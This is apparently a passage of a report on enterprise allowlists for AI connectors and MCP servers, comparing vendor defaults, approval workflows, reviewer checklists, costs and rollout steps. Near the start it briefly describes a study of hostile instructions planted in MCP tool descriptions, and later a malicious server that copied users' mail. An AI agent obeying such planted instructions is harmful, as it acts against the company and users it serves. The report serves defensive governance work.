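Attack experiments usually begin after the point where an allowlist would act. *Log-To-Leak* (2026), for example, tests hostile instructions in the descriptions of MCP tools and assumes that someone has already connected the attacker's server. It acknowledges that tool allowlists and installation reviews can change which attacks are possible, but it doesn't test them. Its success rates therefore apply to agents already connected to a malicious server, and don't measure how many such connections an allowlist would prevent.

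A direct study would have to follow similar companies with and without allowlists, count their connected apps, and record every compromise. A fair comparison would be hard because companies that adopt allowlists probably also take other precautions, such as narrower scopes and faster removal of old tokens, so they might have fewer incidents even if the allowlist did nothing. They may also keep better records and therefore report more of their incidents.

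A company that brings in an allowlist one department at a time could avoid part of this problem by choosing the order at random. Serious breaches would be too rare to compare, but the company could count the unreviewed apps with access to mail or files in each department before and after the allowlist takes effect. It could then tell whether the allowlist reduced what outside apps can reach, though not how many breaches it prevented.

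## Which modes do products set by default, and what does approval cost?

Every product comes with a default mode, which applies unless a company changes it. The table gives the defaults as of 7 October 2026, according to the vendors' documentation. The source for Grok, xAI's assistant, is xAI's *Connector Management*, last updated in June 2026. The main source for Copilot is GitHub's *Overview of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*.

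| Product | What happens to an unlisted app | Who can change this |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Business | Staff may connect it | Workspace administrators, for the whole workspace |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Generally off, though a new workspace starts with a selected set of apps on | Workspace administrators, who can also set it by role |
| Claude Team and Enterprise | Nobody can use it | Owners and Primary Owners |
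| Claude Code | Anyone may connect it | Administrators who control the company's managed settings |
| Copilot Business and Enterprise | No MCP server runs, because MCP is off | Enterprise and organisation owners |
| Grok Business and Enterprise | Nobody can use it | Team admins with read-write permission |
| Zapier Enterprise, accounts created from 5 October 2026 | Members can't run it in a workflow | Owners, super admins and admins |
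| Zapier Enterprise, some older accounts | Members may use it | The same people, but only by blocking single apps |
| Google Workspace | Staff may sign in to it, and it can request data from any unrestricted service | Administrators with the "Service Settings" privilege |

A vendor can set opposite defaults in two of its products. A developer whose company uses Claude can't add the Linear connector to Claude until an Owner enables it, but by default she can connect any MCP server to Claude Code. OpenAI's defaults depend on the plan. Even on Enterprise, members can use plugins from the start, but according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, they can't upload a plugin or create one that uses MCP servers until an administrator allows it.

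Copilot has a single switch for all of MCP, and it is off by default. This looks like the strictest default in the table, but if a company turns MCP on so that one team can connect to a wiki, and has no allowlist, every other server may run too. GitHub recommends keeping the switch on and restricting servers to an approved list if necessary.

Not all account providers block apps by default either. According to Slack's *Set organisation level policies for apps*, members of an Enterprise organisation can install any app in their workspaces until the owners set a policy.

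Several vendors have tightened their defaults since mid-2025 but mostly left existing access alone. Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* describes a September 2025 change that restricts the use of connected apps by default. People who had already authorised an app could keep using it, except through one type of sign-in meant for devices. In November, GitHub (2025) corrected a fault in how Copilot policies pass from an enterprise to its organisations. If the enterprise leaves a policy unconfigured, it is now disabled for its organisations and they can't enable it themselves, but organisations that had already enabled a policy kept it. OpenAI's defaults for new Enterprise workspaces don't change existing ones. A company that signed up years ago may therefore have a more open mode than the table suggests, so its administrator has to check its settings.

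### What a person without an administrator gets

Individual plans are in open mode, within what the vendor offers. Anthropic makes its connector directory available to every user and lets people add custom connectors, although free users can have only one custom connector. OpenAI's plugin directory is open to all plans, but some plugins are limited by plan or region. GitHub's MCP policy doesn't apply to Copilot Free, Pro, Pro+ or Max.

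If she connects a work account to a personal agent, her employer's settings at the account provider still apply.

### Zapier's change of October 2026

Zapier Enterprise accounts created on or after 5 October 2026 use "allowed apps", the allowlist mode, and the list starts empty. Zapier advises admins to add apps before their teams start building. A copy of an earlier Zapier help page lists "restricted apps", the blocklist mode, as the default then.

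Some older Enterprise accounts on Zapier still use restricted apps, a blocklist, and so do Team accounts that upgraded to Enterprise. A workspace added to an existing organisation takes the setting of the most recently created workspace, or allowed apps if that workspace has no setting. A long-standing customer's new workspace can therefore still get a blocklist. Zapier has suspended switching between the modes while it builds a replacement, so for now admins can only request early access to the new controls.

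According to Zapier's help pages, an allowlist keeps staff to vetted or official tools, helps with compliance in fields such as finance and healthcare, gives admins a full view of the apps in use, and keeps tools consistent between teams. The drawback, Zapier says, is that an admin has to allow each new tool before anyone can adopt it. The help pages don't explain the timing of the change. Discussing a wider set of controls, Zapier's chief executive, Wade Foster, said new ideas "are already outrunning the guardrails around them", according to TechIntelPro, though he was announcing a product that Zapier sells.

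The replacement is the single page mentioned earlier, where the default for unreviewed apps will determine whether an account uses an allowlist or a blocklist. Older accounts will move to this page when it is ready.

Even with an empty list, the new default doesn't block apps completely. Zapier acknowledges that members can still connect their accounts at a prohibited app, set up a workflow with it, and load or create test records. Zapier stops them when they try to publish the workflow. By then, they have connected an unapproved app and may have passed real customer records through it as test data.

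The app controls don't cover the API by Zapier tool, so members can use it to reach services that aren't on the allowlist unless an admin separately marks it as a managed app. Three built-in tools (Webhooks, Code and API Request) can reach any API, so an allowlist that includes one of them doesn't limit which services a workflow can contact.

Outside AI agents can use a Zapier account's apps through Zapier MCP, which is on by default for every account. Zapier applies the account's app restrictions to these agents, but an admin can't set separate restrictions for them. Suppose a company trusts QuickBooks in a fixed workflow that records each sale, but doesn't want an agent deciding what to write in its books. If the company allows QuickBooks for the workflow, it also allows it for the agent. It can limit actions inside QuickBooks, but those limits also apply to the workflow. To block the agent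 without limiting the workflow, the company has to ask Zapier to turn off MCP for the workspace.

### How someone asks for an app

In Claude, a member who can't add a connector opens its page in the directory and selects "Request". An Owner or Primary Owner then approves the request, declines it, or declines it and blocks the connector. Requests are on by default for Team plans and off by default for Enterprise plans, where members have to ask another way until an Owner turns requests on.

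Google's procedure begins when Google refuses a sign-in. Google's *Approval workflow for enterprise users to request access to unconfigured apps* (2025) announced it in August 2025. Someone who tries to sign in to an unconfigured app and gets blocked sees an error screen with an option to ask for a review. The full notice describes the feature as on by default, but it does nothing until an administrator restricts unconfigured apps, since otherwise Google refuses nobody. According to Google's *Review & manage third-party app access requests*, the request then goes through these steps:

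1. The app appears on a list called "Apps pending review", which puts the apps with the most requests first.
2. The administrator checks who asked, which organisational units they belong to, and which Google data the app has previously requested from users.
3. She gives the app an access level for up to ten organisational units at a time, blocks it, or dismisses the request.
4. If she configured or blocked the app, she can have Google email the outcome to everyone who asked. The decision can take up to 24 hours to apply.

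| | Claude | Google Workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An Owner or Primary Owner | An administrator with the "Service Settings" privilege |
| What an approval covers | The organisation | The chosen organisational units, at a chosen access level |
| Refusal that leaves the question open | Decline | Dismiss |
| Firm refusal | Decline and block: nobody else can request it until an owner adds it | Block: the app can't request any Google data |

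In Claude, blocking a connector mainly stops further requests for it, because it was already unavailable. In Google, blocking an app prevents it from connecting even if the company later returns to the open default. A dismissed app could connect in that case, because it stays unconfigured.

Google also removes an app from the pending list if nobody configures it within six months. The people who requested the app still can't use it, and the administrator no longer has a reminder that they are waiting.

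The form covers only apps that have no access setting. If an administrator has marked a scheduling agent as Limited and the agent tries to read a restricted service, Google blocks it, and the user can't request more access there.

Slack's *Manage app requests for your workspace* also explains that members may have to request an app again if its developer changes its scopes after installation. If the reviewer refuses the new scopes, members can keep using the existing version. This review catches an app that asks for more access, but it would not catch a change like the one in postmark-mcp, which copied people's mail using access it already had.

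Since December 2025, GitHub (2025) has let organisations accept app requests from members and outside collaborators, from members only, or from nobody. Turning requests off saves reviewers time but removes their best source of information about what staff need.

### What a reviewer should check

Vendors' guidance covers most of what a reviewer needs to ask, though no single vendor's list covers it all:

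- Who runs the app? Anthropic advises connecting only to servers from trusted organisations. The reviewer can confirm this on the service's own website, which would have exposed the fake Postmark server.
- What data does it request, and does the task need it? Google's pending list helps here, because it shows the Google services an app has asked for.
- Which actions can it take? OpenAI tells administrators to review the available action controls, provider permissions and terms of each app.
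- Where does the data go? Anthropic warns that connected services process data on their own infrastructure, possibly outside the United States. A company that has limited Claude's own processing to the US hasn't limited theirs.
- Does anyone maintain it? For MCP servers, Cline recommends reading the source code on GitHub, evaluating how the server accesses data, and checking for active maintenance and good security practices.
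- What has the developer disclosed? Slack's *Security recommendations for approving apps* points to a tab in its store where some developers describe their security and compliance practices. These are the developers' own statements.

The reviewer should also record how to end the connection and who will do it, because SpyCloud's Drift token still worked after SpyCloud stopped being a customer.

This guidance mostly lists things to check and leaves the company to decide what passes. "Active maintenance", for example, could mean a release last week or one last year. Two reviewers at the same company may reach different decisions unless someone writes down a standard, such as requiring a second reviewer before an app gets permission to send mail.

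OpenAI reviews plugins with its "Verified" badge for quality, reliability and usefulness, but says the badge doesn't replace an organisation's own privacy, security or vendor review. In healthcare workspaces, an administrator may have to accept a notice about patient data before enabling an app, but OpenAI says that accepting it doesn't authorise the app to process that data.

### What approval costs

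The most visible burden of approval is the reviewer's time. Suppose staff request nine apps a month, each review takes two hours, and the reviewer can spare 12 hours a month. She completes six reviews, so the backlog grows by three apps a month and reaches 36 after a year. If she works through them in order, a new request will then wait six months, which is also when Google starts removing apps from its pending list. If she instead follows Google's order, which puts popular apps first, she may never review a specialist tool that only one person needs.

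Waiting for approval often wastes more staff time than the review takes. If an app would save 20 people half an hour a week each, every week of delay loses ten hours, while the review takes two. The reviewer doesn't feel this loss when she puts off a request, because it falls on other departments. Many requested apps would save nobody any time, so the average loss may be much lower.

Some refusals also waste time because people can't tell what happened. Products vary a lot in how much they explain. ChatGPT can label a plugin "Disabled by admin", Google lets administrators write their own message for blocked apps, and Slack's store shows members which apps need approval and which the company has ruled out. In Claude Code, a server blocked by policy can simply disappear. Anthropic describes a case in its cloud sessions where the agent starts with only the company's fixed set of servers and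 the session doesn't show the user which others were left out. The names of the omitted servers go to a log that few users would think to open.

Claude Code has no built-in catalogue of approved servers for users to browse, so Anthropic suggests posting the list and the commands for adding each server where staff will find them, such as an internal wiki. Preparing that page should take no more than an afternoon.

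Security teams worry most that requiring approval will lead staff to use tools the company doesn't manage. An employee who can't get an app approved can open a personal account with another agent in a few minutes. Even if the account provider blocks that agent from her work mailbox, she can upload files to the agent, and the company then has no record of what she shared and no way to revoke access.

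None of the sources here measures how often a refusal leads to this. The TechRepublic writer mentioned earlier relied on experience, and vendors that sell governance tools have an interest in making the problem sound common. The Vercel breach began with a tool that an employee had connected individually, but neither company's statement suggests that the employee had first asked for an approved one and been turned down. A company can get some evidence by asking staff, without threat of punishment, what they use when an app is unavailable.

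### Making approval cheaper

Many requests don't need a full review. If three of the nine monthly requests in the example are for websites that only need a login, Google's middle setting for unconfigured apps removes them from the queue. The reviewer then has just enough time for the other six, so a busy month would still leave a backlog.

A list for one team also takes less work than a list for everyone, because the reviewer considers only that team's data. On Enterprise and Edu plans, ChatGPT's administrators can give an app to selected roles, but on the Business plan they can only turn it on or off for the whole workspace. GitHub lets a company mark its MCP lists as overridable, so teams can set their own on top of the company's baseline. Zapier's admins can make individual exceptions for a person or a team.

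These exceptions make it harder to withdraw access later. When a Zapier member's own settings conflict with her team's, the broader permission applies. After an admin removes one person's right to create sales leads, that person can still create them if her team can. Each additional list a company keeps is another place someone has to check after a breach.

Software can also handle routine decisions. OpenAI's Admin plugin can automatically grant requests for feature access that meet a company's criteria and send the exceptions to a person. A company could do the same for apps, for example by automatically approving any read-only connection to public data. The criteria need careful review because a mistake in them would affect every request that fits.

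A deadline helps with the remaining requests. The company could promise an answer within five working days and pass any late requests to the reviewer's manager. Approving late requests automatically would be a mistake, because the hardest reviews take longest and are often for the apps with the most access. If the reviewer needs more time, she can at least tell the requester which approved app does a similar job.

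### Recording what people use before blocking anything

A company that moves from open mode to an allowlist can avoid much of the disruption by first recording which apps people use. Claude Code can log the names of the MCP servers and tools that users call, if the company turns on this detail and collects the logs. Google keeps a list of accessed apps, which administrators can download, and shows the number of users and the services requested for each app. The list can be one or two days out of date. Neither record includes what staff do with other agents in personal accounts, unless those agents access the company's Google data.

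The recording period has to be long enough to include infrequent work. Four weeks will usually capture monthly invoices but may miss a quarterly report, so it helps to ask departments about such jobs.

Admins could then approve every app on the record. Zapier recommends something close to this. It tells admins that "every app in active use belongs on your allowed list" and that they should allow whole suites, such as Google Workspace or Microsoft 365, rather than single apps. This avoids broken workflows, but it also approves any bad app that staff have already connected. At Vercel, for example, such a record would probably have included Context AI's tool.

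A safer approach is to temporarily approve the apps already in use and review those with the most access first. An app that one person has connected to her whole mailbox should come before one that 200 people use only to sign in. If the company finds 120 apps and 20 of them can read mail or files, one person spending two hours on each app can review those 20 in a week, while reviewing all 120 would take six weeks.

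Enforcement can then begin with a small group. GitHub advises companies to pilot its managed settings on a few devices before a broad release, and Google lets an administrator change the setting for unconfigured apps one department at a time. A good pilot group uses a wide range of apps and includes people who will report problems. An IT department that already knows the rules will probably report too few problems.

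Before the list takes effect for everyone, staff need to know which apps will stop working, when, and how to request an app. In Zapier, the admin should watch for held workflow steps over the following days. Once the admin permits an app, members can replay the held runs, so a short interruption need not lose any work. Other products may not recover as easily, so a team whose workflows handle payments may need its apps approved before the list applies to it.
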